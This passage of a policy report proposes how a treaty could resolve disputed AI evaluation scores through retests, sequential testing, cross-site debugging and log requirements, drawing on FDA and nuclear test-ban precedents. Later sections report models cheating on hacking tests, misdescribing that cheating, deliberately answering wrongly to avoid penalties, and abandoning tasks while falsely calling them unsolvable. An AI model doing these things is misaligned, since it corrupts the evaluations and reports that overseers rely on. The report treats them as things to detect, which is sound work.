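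Even a single retest can bias the outcome. A model with a long-run score of 62% has a 17% chance of scoring under a 60% threshold at one site. If only the host party can demand a retest, and the new score replaces the old one, the host will demand one whenever the first score is over the threshold. This raises the chance of a final score under the threshold to 30%. If both parties can demand a retest, whoever loses the first test will demand a second, so the second score always decides the outcome. The chance is then 17% again, and the two tests are no more accurate than one. Averaging the two scores would cut the chance to about 8.5%.

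### Testing into compliance

American drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Manufacturers test each batch of a medicine, for example to check that it contains 90–110% of the stated amount of its active ingredient. Some manufacturers repeated a failed test until they got a pass and then ignored the failure, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls "testing into compliance". *A History of the OOS Problem* (BioPharm International, 2007) explains that a retest is another draw from the same range of possible results, so a pass is no more valid than the failure before it.

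The leading ruling is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, decided in 1993 by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The government argued that a batch fails after one failing result unless the firm can invalidate that result. Barr, a drug manufacturer, argued that a batch fails only if further tests confirm the first result. Judge Alfred Wolin did not fully accept either view. He required firms to investigate a failing result before they retest, to finish the investigation within 30 business days, and to decide beforehand when testing will end. If the results are still unsatisfactory at that point, the firm must reject the batch.

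Judge Wolin declined to set a number of retests, though he ruled out releasing a batch when only half or two-thirds of its results pass. In a footnote, he cited an inspector's testimony that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome a failure but that seven out of eight possibly could. Some firms turned this into a fixed rule of seven retests. BioPharm International blames the judge for that rule and calls the number unscientific. The ruling itself rejects any inflexible retesting rule, but the magazine is right that the number should depend on how variable the test is.

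The FDA sent a summary of the ruling to its district offices and added parts of it to its inspection guide, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. The agency's current advice, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is non-binding and covers chemical tests. It tells firms to set the maximum number of retests in writing and not to change it in response to the results. A retest replaces the first result only if the laboratory clearly identifies an error. Otherwise, the firm must report and consider every result.

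In one of the FDA's examples, a batch first measures 89.5%, just under the limit, and seven retests then give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The firm might still release the batch if a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong with it.

A treaty can adopt the fixed maximum, the duty to investigate first and the ban on discarding unexplained results, but it shouldn't copy the seven retests. In the FDA's example, the retests agree to within 0.3 points and the first result is more than nine points away from them. Honest sites in the reference case differ by 2.3 points on average, so one score will rarely stand out as clearly.

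### Who may ask, on what ground and by when

The host party and the inspectorate both need the right to request a retest. Other parties could send objections to the inspectorate, which would decide whether to request one. MLPerf, an industry benchmark of how fast computers train and run AI models, has a similar process. Competitors who object to a result first try to settle the matter with the company that submitted it, and a review committee then considers the objection. MLPerf's organisers say the purpose is to ensure fairness, not to litigate details in order to disqualify competitors. Rival governments would be tempted to use retests to disqualify each other's results over details, so each side should get only one request per model version. MLPerf's submitters can also vote by a two-thirds majority to depart from the rules, which would be risky in a treaty because a bloc of rivals could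 outvote the host party.

The reason for requesting a retest should determine what kind of retest follows. The sites' logs should be checked first, as in the Barr ruling, because they may show a fault in the test that explains the disagreement without another run.

| What the parties find | Retest | Effect on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| A documented fault that could have changed one site's score | That site repeats its test | The new score replaces the faulty one, which stays on record |
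| No fault, but a gap larger than the tolerance | A referee site tests the model | All scores count |
| No fault, a gap within the tolerance and an average in the undecided zone | A referee site tests the model if either side asks | All scores count |
| No fault, a gap within the tolerance and an average outside the undecided zone | None | The average stands |

A referee site is a third site, named in advance, whose test the parties use when their own scores conflict. The reference case belongs in the third row because its 5.0-point gap is within the 5.7-point tolerance and its average of 59.5% is inside the undecided zone.

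Each site should register every official run with the inspectorate before it starts, so that nobody can secretly discard a bad one. After the court case, Barr had to report failing results on reintroduced products for two years after the FDA approved their validation. The only exception was for documented laboratory errors, according to Pink Sheet. A treaty could impose similar extra reporting on a site that had hidden runs.

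A party probably needs no more than ten working days after the exchange of scores to request a retest. The referee could then have 30 working days, which leaves little spare time if an independent evaluation needs at least 20.

The side that requests a retest should pay for it, and get its money back if the retest changes the model's status or reveals a fault at the other site. Nine runs cost about $45,000, which won't deter a government with a leading AI company to protect, so the limit on requests has to prevent overuse. A common fund could pay for states that can't afford a retest.

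### The same frozen model

The FDA distinguishes between retesting the original sample and resampling, which may mean taking new material from the batch. In the Barr case, the New Jersey court allowed resampling only in limited circumstances, such as when evidence showed that the first sample was unrepresentative. For an AI model, the original sample is a frozen copy of the version that the sites first tested.

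The developer should make a copy of the model before the first official run, including the weights and the software and settings used to run them. The developer then calculates a cryptographic hash of the files and deposits the hash with the inspectorate. The hash is a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single bit of the files. Before a retest, the site recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the deposited one. The sites should also keep the original scaffold, containers and protocol edition, but use new random seeds.

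Model weights can be copied exactly and don't run out, unlike the samples that chemical inspectors split between laboratories. But anyone who steals a copy has the whole model. To reduce that risk, the developer could keep the frozen copy on a sealed machine that opens only when the host party and the inspectorate both use their keys, and let the referee run its test there. The referee would have to use its own staff and software, because otherwise the result would partly depend on the developer's.

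A hash is much less useful when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because outsiders can't see which files produce the answers. If the service supports deterministic inference, sites can send it a fixed set of prompts during both tests and check that the replies match.

### The same tasks or reserved ones

Retesting the frozen version on the original 500 tasks lets the sites compare their logs task by task and keeps the tolerance at 5.7 points.

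However, each use of the test tasks makes a leak more likely. NAAIMES warns that systems trained on the contents of a benchmark may score higher on it than on unseen tasks. A developer trying to avoid a duty could instead train its next model to fail the leaked tasks. The developer can't retrain a frozen version, so leaks after the first test mainly threaten the testing of later versions.

Reserved tasks are a secret set that nobody has used in an official test. If a retest uses them, luck in the choice of tasks no longer affects the original and retest scores equally. In the reference case, this adds a variance of 2.55 squared points to the 4.25 for a site's nine-run average, so the two-site tolerance grows from 5.7 points to 2.77 × √(4.25 + 2.55), or 7.2 points. If every site in the dispute runs the same reserved tasks, the tolerance between them returns to 5.7 points, but each site has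 to pay for another nine runs.

A good default is to retest a frozen version on the original tasks and a new version on reserved ones. A party should also get reserved tasks if it has evidence that the original set leaked before the first test. The reserved tasks have to be as difficult as the originals, so the parties could write 1,500 tasks together and divide them randomly into three sets. The difference between one model's long-run scores on two such sets would still have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Grouping the tasks by difficulty and dividing each group randomly would reduce this.

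### Which site, and what applies meanwhile

The parties should draw the referee site by lot from an approved list before anyone has a score. If they choose it afterwards, each will push for a site that tends to produce the result it wants. The referee should be independent of both sides and shouldn't know the earlier scores, which could influence how it treats errors and doubtful answers. The FDA recommends that a second analyst doing a retest be at least as experienced as the first. For a referee site, a recent pass in a proficiency test would serve the same purpose.

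A retest request shouldn't suspend duties that already apply. Under the FDA's guidance, if a batch's results are still unsatisfactory after the planned retests, the firm must reject the batch or hold it pending further investigation. In the reference case, the duties to notify and to tighten security, and the ban on publishing the weights, would therefore stay in force during the retest.

### How to combine the scores

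Suppose the referee tests the frozen model on the same 500 tasks and gets 63.4%. The three scores are now 57.0%, 62.0% and 63.4%. The next table applies a plain 60% cutoff to the reference case and to two other models, each tested once at each of three sites.

| Rule | Reference case | A model at 62% escapes the duty | A model at 58% gets the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest score counts | 63.4%, over | 17% | 17% |
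| The best score for the developer counts | 57.0%, under | 42% | 0.5% |
| The best score for a rival counts | 63.4%, over | 0.5% | 42% |
| The average of all scores counts | 60.8%, over | 5% | 5% |
| The median counts | 62.0%, over | 7% | 7% |

After a retest, averaging all the scores is the most accurate method if all test sites are honest. Using only the latest score ignores the earlier results, and using only the best score favours whichever side benefits from it.

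The median is slightly less accurate than the average but harder to manipulate. If the host party had reported 54.5% instead of 57.0%, the average would have fallen just below 60%, while the median would have stayed at 62.0%. The treaty could use the average by default and the median if the scores are unusually far apart.

The FDA opposes averaging a failed first test with its retests, because the average hides how much the results vary. In its example, measurements of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which just meets the specification, although the retests tend to confirm the first failure. Measurements of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but mainly suggest that the results are unreliable. BioPharm International counters that an average properly estimates the centre of a distribution, and that testers can monitor the spread with the standard deviation. This argument works well for AI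 scores, since every site measures the same frozen model. The parties should still publish all three scores and check their spread before averaging them.

That check needs a wider limit than the two-site tolerance of 5.7 points, because the range of three honestly reported scores tends to be wider than the gap between two. The 95% limit for three scores is 3.31 × 2.06, or 6.8 points. The highest and lowest scores in the reference case differ by 6.4 points, so the three scores are compatible.

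### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The parties could also keep adding sites until the result is clear, but they can't use the ordinary 95% limits after each one. With a fixed number of sites, a model at exactly 60% has a 10% chance of landing outside the undecided zone. If the parties instead check the running average after every site and stop the first time it leaves the zone, that chance rises to about 26% within five sites.

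Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, avoids this problem by fixing the stopping limits in advance. The parties choose two scores, such as 59% and 61%, and agree to accept either verdict for a model whose long-run score falls between them. After each site's test, they calculate how many times likelier the scores so far would be if the model's long-run score were 61% rather than 59%. They declare the model "over" once the scores are 19 times likelier at 61%, and "under" once they are 19 times likelier at 59%. Otherwise, they test at another site. These limits keep the chance of a wrong verdict at about 5% or less for a model whose long-run score is 59% or 61%.

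In the reference case, this simplifies to adding up each score's distance from 60% and stopping when the total reaches 6.3 points in either direction:

- after the host party's 57.0%, the total is −3.0
- after the inspectorate's 62.0%, it is −1.0
- after the referee's 63.4%, it is +2.4

The test would therefore continue. For a model at 59% or 61%, it needs about 7 sites on average, compared with about 12 in a plan with a fixed number of sites. For a model at exactly 60%, it needs about 13 on average and could take many more.

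*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to single attempts by AI agents. Distinguishing a 90% pass rate from 80% takes about 109 trials if the number is fixed in advance. With Wald's test, the expected number is 52 if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 trials in both cases. The saving is therefore probably closer to half than the claimed 69%.

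ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006) notes that sequential plans have the smallest average sample size among plans with similar error rates. They can take a long time to reach a decision when quality is close to the limit, so ISO sets a maximum number of inspections, after which a separate rule forces a decision. ISO also forbids inspectors from switching to another type of plan once they have begun.

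ISO warns that sequential plans are slow when each test takes a long time and several could run at once. If each site needs 30 working days, testing seven sites one after another would take about ten months, while testing twelve at the same time would take six weeks. For a fast-moving technology, the delay may matter more than the benefit of testing fewer sites.

Wald's error rates also depend on the parties following the stopping rule, and a government might end the tests early for political reasons. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval may fail if the results influence when testing stops. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are valid together, remains reliable whenever the testers stop. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) says that newer methods with this property can match Wald's test when the alternative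 is known in advance.

This protection widens the undecided zone. With one standard confidence sequence, tuned for about three sites, the three-site zone would grow from 58.0–62.0% to about 56.7–63.3%. A treaty that allows only one referee test doesn't need this protection, because it can apply the ordinary limits once, after all three scores are in.

### When the retest settles nothing

The average in the reference case is now 60.8%. With three sites, the undecided zone is 60 ± 1.64 × 2.06/√3, or 58.0% to 62.0%, so the average is still inside it. If the parties know nothing else about the model, there is about a 75% chance that its long-run score is at or above the threshold. The referee's 63.4% alone would just be enough for an "over" verdict, but the parties have no good reason to ignore the other two scores.

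Adding tests would narrow the zone only slowly. To narrow it to one point on either side of the threshold, the parties would need about twelve sites, since (1.64 × 2.06/1)² ≈ 11.4. That would cost about $540,000. There may also not be twelve suitable government sites, because NAAIMES has only ten members. Even with twelve sites, a model with a long-run score of 61% would have only a 50% chance of an "over" verdict. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 27 sites.

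The clause therefore needs a default for cases that remain undecided after the referee's test. The ladder of duties can supply one if the parties have adopted it. With three sites, notification begins at 58.0%, tighter security at 59.0% and full restrictions at 62.0%. A score of 60.8% triggers the first two duties but not the third, so the developer's duties are the same as before the retest. A simple "over or under" treaty could instead compare the average with 59.0%, which gives a model at exactly 60% a 20% chance of being classed as under. In either case, the result should be final for that model version unless someone later documents a fault in one of the tests.

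### Delay and new versions as ways to escape

A party can also make a result useless by delaying it. Suppose a developer replaces its model every six months, and a dispute involves two rounds, each with 30 working days for checking logs and 30 for a new test. The dispute would take about five and a half months, almost as long as the model is on the market. If duties were suspended in the meantime, the developer would never have to comply.

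Keeping the duties in force removes most of this incentive, but the host party may still obstruct a retest that could lead to full restrictions. If the host doesn't provide the frozen copy within five working days, for example, the treaty could move the model up one step on the ladder until the host provides it. In the reference case, the developer would then have to keep the model inside the company. A rival might also delay a retest to prolong restrictions on a competitor. If the referee misses its deadline through no fault of the host, the parties should therefore use the average of the first two scores as the final result.

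Any small change to the weights produces a technically different model. If each new version cancels the old result, a developer can keep releasing variants until one passes. Suppose a model at 60% is under full restrictions and each test has a 5% chance of lifting them. Ten nearly identical variants tested at different sites would have a 40% chance of at least one passing, the same as ten retests of one model.

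The treaty should therefore apply a model's status to every later version built from the same weights until that version passes an exit test. It could allow one such test every three months, always on reserved tasks, and average the new score with earlier ones unless the developer shows that it has removed the relevant ability. The inspectorate could check this claim by briefly retraining the new version on practice tasks. If the old score quickly returns, the developer has probably suppressed the ability without removing it.

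## Tracing the cause of a disagreement

Suppose the host party in the reference case had scored 54.0% instead of 57.0%. The inspectorate's 62.0% would then be 8.0 points higher, well outside the 5.7-point tolerance. It would be better to look for the cause before going to a referee site, because a third score wouldn't explain why the first two differ. If one site's software has a fault, averaging its score with the others would leave part of the error in the result. Three governments' institutes looked for the cause first in a 2024 test where nothing depended on the result.

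### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called NAAIMES. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model, so they didn't mind that two of the tests were probably too easy. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded their choices of prompts and settings.

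| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

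All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples on GSM8K and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software parsed the model's text differently to extract the final answer, and a parser that expects another format can mark a correct answer wrong. They had also set different token limits, and a low limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After they made corrections, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

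The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by even more. The American institute had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its F1 score was 9.4 points above the British one. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. Debugging couldn't close the gap between the scores, because each institute's software did what its staff intended. The network responded by reporting the range of scores that different prompting strategies produced. That is useful for research, but a treaty needs a single score to compare with the threshold.

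The pilot was an easy case because each institute could test an open model without relying on its developer, the questions were short, and correcting a score had no legal effect. Governments have had little practice since. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts only two later joint exercises that the network has published, the last in July 2025 and without the United States.

### Faults and choices

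A fault is a departure from the protocol or from what a site meant to do, while a choice is a difference that the protocol allows. If the protocol sets a token limit and one site used a lower one, that is a fault, and the site should repeat its test. If the protocol doesn't mention worked examples, a site that uses four and a site that uses none have both followed it, so the difference is a choice.

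Choices about how to set up a test can matter far more than the 2024 pilot suggests. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes how the Korean and Singaporean institutes ran the same three models on the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios, ten times each. For the strongest model, 39.4% of Singapore's runs met every criterion for correct work and safe handling of data, compared with 8.2% of Korea's. The institutes had agreed on the main features of the scaffold and the marking criteria, but built their test environments separately. Baek, Noh and colleagues say in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that they wanted to find out whether building the environments separately affected the results.

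The scoring rule widened the gap because one missed criterion disqualified a run. When the institutes counted the correctness criteria separately, the model met 85% of them in Singapore and 73% in Korea. The Singaporean institute attributes the difference to set-up and scaffolding, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Treaty parties would need to know which design choice mattered before they could agree on one.

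Once the parties trace a disagreement to a setting, they have to choose an option knowing the score each one produces. To prevent bargaining, they could apply the rule already suggested for exchanged configurations, that both sites use whichever does better on practice tasks. The next edition of the protocol should then specify that setting.

Joint debugging can also be biased, because people search hardest for mistakes behind a score that looks wrong and tend to stop once the scores agree. If two of three sites share a fault, the parties may "correct" the only site that was right. The parties should examine every site's logs equally closely, apply each correction wherever the same fault occurs, and report all corrections, including those that widen the gap.

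### The order of the checks

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks, because an early answer may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

| Check | What it can reveal | Extra cost in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Compare configurations | Different versions, limits or settings | Staff time |
| Rescore one site's transcripts with the other's grader | Parsing and grading differences | Staff time and a little computing |
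| Exchange set-ups | Whether the gap comes from the set-up or the site | $30,000 to $90,000 |
| Read transcripts of the tasks that differ | The specific cause | Staff time and a reviewing model |

The parties can compare configurations mostly by computer, matching file hashes, version numbers and lists of settings. They should also read a few transcripts, because a list may omit something nobody thought to specify. For example, CAISI, the American center, ran SWE-Bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI discovered the difference from transcripts the others had posted, since the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which setup was right.

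For the second check, each site runs the other's grader on its own stored transcripts. If the host party's 54.0% becomes 60.0%, the difference between graders accounts for 6.0 of the 8.0 points, and the remaining 2.0 are within tolerance. Rescoring would have exposed a parsing fault like the one in the pilot, but not a low token limit, because no grader can recover an answer the model never got to write. Grading faults can be large. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one set of tasks by 16%.

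### Exchanging set-ups

If the graders agree, the parties can exchange set-ups. A set-up here means everything that one site can send to another as files, including the scaffold, prompts, containers and settings. What remains at the site is its computers, its staff and its connection to the model. Each site runs the other's set-up on the same frozen model and the same 500 tasks, which adds two scores to the two the parties already have. The results might look like this:

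| | Host party's set-up | Inspectorate's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| At the host party's site | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| At the inspectorate's site | 55.5% | 62.0% |

Changing the set-up raises the score by 6.0 points at the host party's site and by 6.5 at the inspectorate's, or 6.25 on average. Changing the site raises the score by 1.5 points with the host party's set-up and by 2.0 with the inspectorate's, or 1.75 on average. The averages add up to the original 8.0-point gap, so the set-up accounts for more than three-quarters of it. The site effect is no larger than the parties should expect from ordinary variation between sites.

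With nine runs in each cell, run-to-run variation leaves each average effect uncertain by about 1.0 point either way. At $10 per attempt, nine runs in each of the two new cells would cost $90,000. Three runs in each would cost $30,000 and raise the uncertainty to about 1.4 points, which is still small enough to distinguish 6.25 from 1.75.

The effects don't always add up this way. Suppose the inspectorate's set-up scores only 54.5% at the host party's site, and the host party's set-up scores 54.2% at the inspectorate's. The high score then appears only when the inspectorate's set-up runs on its own computers. Perhaps that set-up installs large software packages and the host party's containers run out of memory, as in Anthropic's tests. Repeating either site's own test could not have revealed this.

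The parties can narrow down the cause further by swapping one component at a time, such as the prompt or the tools. Three runs of each new combination cost another $15,000, so the parties should use the transcripts to choose which components to swap.

### Reading the transcripts that differ

Two sites with nine runs each produce 9,000 transcripts, too many for people to read in full. A table of passes and failures by task helps reviewers choose which transcripts to read first. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, its number of passes at two equivalent sites will differ by seven or more out of nine only about once in 760 tasks. The reference case has about 225 tasks with even odds, so even one difference that large deserves attention.

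The way the gap is spread across tasks can also help identify its cause. An 8-point gap equals 40 tasks. If the model almost always solves 40 particular tasks at one site and almost never solves them at the other, those tasks probably share a specific problem, such as a missing file. If its success rate is instead about 18 points lower across all 225 uncertain tasks, a smaller token budget or a weaker version of the model is more likely.

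*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by staff from AISI, CAISI and other organisations. It recommends settling the purpose of the analysis, organising the logs and reading some by hand before building an automated scanner. The scanner can be a simple text search or a language model with a marking scheme. The guide also advises evaluators to deal with faults in the environment before they draw conclusions about the model's behaviour. Useful transcripts to sample include attempts that hit a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

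Their main example is an unexpectedly low score on the hacking test Cybench. Some transcripts showed the model declining steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers had a language model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Its labels matched the researcher's 99% of the time. The researchers then found that some models had abandoned tasks while claiming the tasks were unsolvable, and widened their definition of an indirect refusal.

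In a dispute, each party could build a scanner that tends to find what that party wants. The parties should agree on the marking scheme before they scan, apply it to both sites' transcripts, and have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that combines the verdicts of several reviewing models and gives each model the intended solution to the task. The parties could use models from different developers, since graders sometimes favour output from models similar to themselves. Dubois and colleagues say it is still unclear how much a scanner's results vary when evaluators repeat the scan, or how many examples they need to validate the scanner.

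### Causes that averages hide

If the developer hosts the model, it may give one site a weaker version or slower service than the other, intentionally or not. Someone looking only at the average score could mistake this for poor elicitation by that site.

To check, each site can run its own set-up through the other's connection to the model. If the low score now appears at the other site, the parties can send the same prompts to the service behind that connection and to the frozen copy on the sealed machine, then compare the answers. They should mix these prompts with ordinary requests so that the developer can't easily recognise them. A developer that serves the weaker version to both sites won't cause a disagreement, so the inspectorate should make this comparison even when the scores match.

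A model can also raise its score at one site by exploiting the test, for example by finding a published answer online. CAISI's researchers Hamin and Edelman found that such exploits succeeded in at least 4.8% of logs from one internal hacking test, compared with 0.3% on Cybench. At a rate of 4.8%, exploits would account for 24 of the 500 tasks in the reference case. If only one site had closed the loophole, that alone could use up most of the tolerance. The parties have to count these attempts the same way at both sites, since METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted them.

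To find out whether a model cheated, reviewers need the record of what it did, because asking the model is unreliable. They then have to recount the score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempts at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, but many of those attempts may have failed, so the rate is a poor guide to how much the score changed.

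Deliberate underperformance is harder to establish, because an intentional failure can look like a lack of ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would be penalised. A model might underperform deliberately at only one site if something there reveals that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues note that error messages in one benchmark exposed a folder path containing the word "benchmark".

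The parties can remove the suspected cue at one site, keep everything else the same and run the test again. If the score rises by more than chance would explain, the cue affected the model's performance, and the site should repeat its official runs without it. A higher score wouldn't prove that the developer had trained the model to fail, because a refusal, a confusing instruction or a safeguard left on by mistake could produce the same pattern. Reviewers should rule these out first.

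### Minimum records

None of these checks is possible if a site keeps only its final score. Kirgis and colleagues divide the necessary records into what the agent received, what it did, and what it submitted and how the grader judged it. The protocol could require every site to keep the following:

| Record | Why the parties need it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model files where available, scaffold, containers, tasks and grader | To confirm that both sites used the same versions |
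| The full input at every step, including instructions added by the scaffold or provider | To find differences that the list of settings omits |
| All model outputs, with the reasoning where the site can see it | To look for refusals and signs of deliberate failure |
| Every command, tool result and error, with its time | To find environment faults and exploits |
| Tokens, memory and time used, and why the attempt ended | To tell a wrong answer from an interrupted one |
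| The submitted answer, and the grader's input, marking scheme and decision | To rescore the attempt |
| All repeated, excluded and abandoned attempts | To check that nobody selected the results |

Each site should deposit a hash of its logs with the inspectorate at the end of every run, so that nobody can alter the logs undetected once a dispute begins. If a site can't produce the logs for a run, it should have to repeat that run. The treaty could set how long sites must keep their logs, perhaps until two years after the model's last official test.

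### When the parties can't share everything

Transcripts contain the secret tasks, and transcripts of successful attempts may amount to instructions for an attack. They can also reveal a developer's hidden reasoning format or a government's elicitation methods. A rival state will rarely hand over full transcripts, even if it has nothing to hide about the score.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. When evaluators can't share a dataset, they can describe how they made and validated it, provide metadata, and perhaps include invented examples. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least the configurations and the method used to review transcripts.

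A treaty could go further, because much of the diagnosis doesn't require a party to give up its transcripts. The sites can exchange a table of passes and failures that identifies tasks only by number. To rescore the transcripts, the inspectorate can send its grader to the host party's site, watch it run and take away only the scores. It can do the same with a scanner that counts error messages or refusals. If reviewers have to read full transcripts, they could read them in a secure room without taking copies.

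If the parties agree to share a sample, they should draw it at random after each site has deposited its hashes. A sample of 60 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of transcripts. For a fault that affects 1%, they would need about 300 transcripts to have the same chance. Reviewers also have to recognise the fault, which is difficult if the host party has blacked out the relevant lines. For material that neither side will show the other, the remaining option is confidential review by arbitrators.

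## How arms control has handled contested measurements

The closest precedent for an AI threshold is a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited the size of nuclear tests. The two countries took another 16 years to agree on how to measure that size. Inspectors of nuclear material and chemical weapons have more developed procedures for handling disputes, and so did the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

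### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and one kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT.

Measurement had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons as the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. One Soviet participant recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that officials printed the treaty with a blank for the threshold, and the two leaders settled the number in Moscow. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 at the defence secretary's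 insistence. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these levels, and 150 interfered least with American weapons development.

An AI threshold may come about in the same way, which needn't make it a bad one. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, wrote the main technical study of the treaty, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). The office advises against setting such a limit just below the point where slightly larger tests would be especially valuable, because small breaches are the hardest to prove.

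### From a tremor to a yield

Neither country could put instruments at the other's test site, so each relied on distant seismometers. Seismologists first measured the waves that travel through the body of the Earth and calculated a magnitude:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

A is the largest movement in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one wave cycle, and C corrects for distance. They averaged the results from many stations and converted the magnitude to a yield Y using

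magnitude = a + b × log(Y) + bias correction

They estimated a and b from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves well. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and without a correction the Nevada formula made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

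The Americans had seen this effect in their own tests. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, as van der Vink and Paine report.

The Office of Technology Assessment puts the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 units on the logarithmic magnitude scale. The American government kept its values of a and b secret, but if b were 0.8, an uncorrected difference of 0.35 would multiply the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7. A legal 150-kiloton test would then appear to be about 410 kilotons. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to increase its correction, and it did so several times.

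### How the United States came to allege breaches

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Seismic evidence had raised suspicion because some Soviet tests produced larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty was signed.

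Both patterns had innocent explanations. The magnitudes depended on the bias correction, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic site. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many exceeded the limit. Columbia University's Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated that the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976 to 1986 averaged 150 kilotons, with a maximum of 161, which is what one would expect from a country testing right up to the limit.

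Seismologists described their accuracy with an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true yield has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The office calculated these ranges for an explosion measured at 150 kilotons:

| Uncertainty factor | 95% range | 50% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 to 300 kilotons | 118 to 191 kilotons |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 kilotons | 130 to 173 kilotons |
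| 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons | 138 to 164 kilotons |

The Defense Department told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The office objected that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. It put the chance of three such explosions in a row all measuring that low at about 1 in 64,000.

The second figure is too reassuring because it treats the errors as independent. The office says that most of the uncertainty came from the uncalibrated test site, which would affect all three estimates in the same direction. But the office was right that a cheat could exploit only the part of the error that repeats, since random error might just as easily make an illegal test look even larger than it was. In an AI treaty, a consistent difference between sites would likewise give a dishonest party more room to cheat than run-to-run variation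 would.

American officials also changed their minds about how much accuracy was enough. In 1974 they considered a factor of 2 adequate, which is equivalent to about 2.5 in the table because they used a different confidence level. By the late 1980s they wanted 1.3. The office notes that many people thought officials chose this figure because it matched the claimed accuracy of the on-site method the administration was promoting. Parties can prevent such shifts by writing the tolerance into the treaty's annex, as suggested earlier for AI scores.

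Experts disagreed in public. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that incorrect claims of Soviet cheating came from neglecting geology. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that remote seismology wasn't accurate enough to verify the treaty effectively. Both could be right, because a method can be too imprecise to prove compliance without providing good evidence of a breach.

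### A clause for accidental breaches

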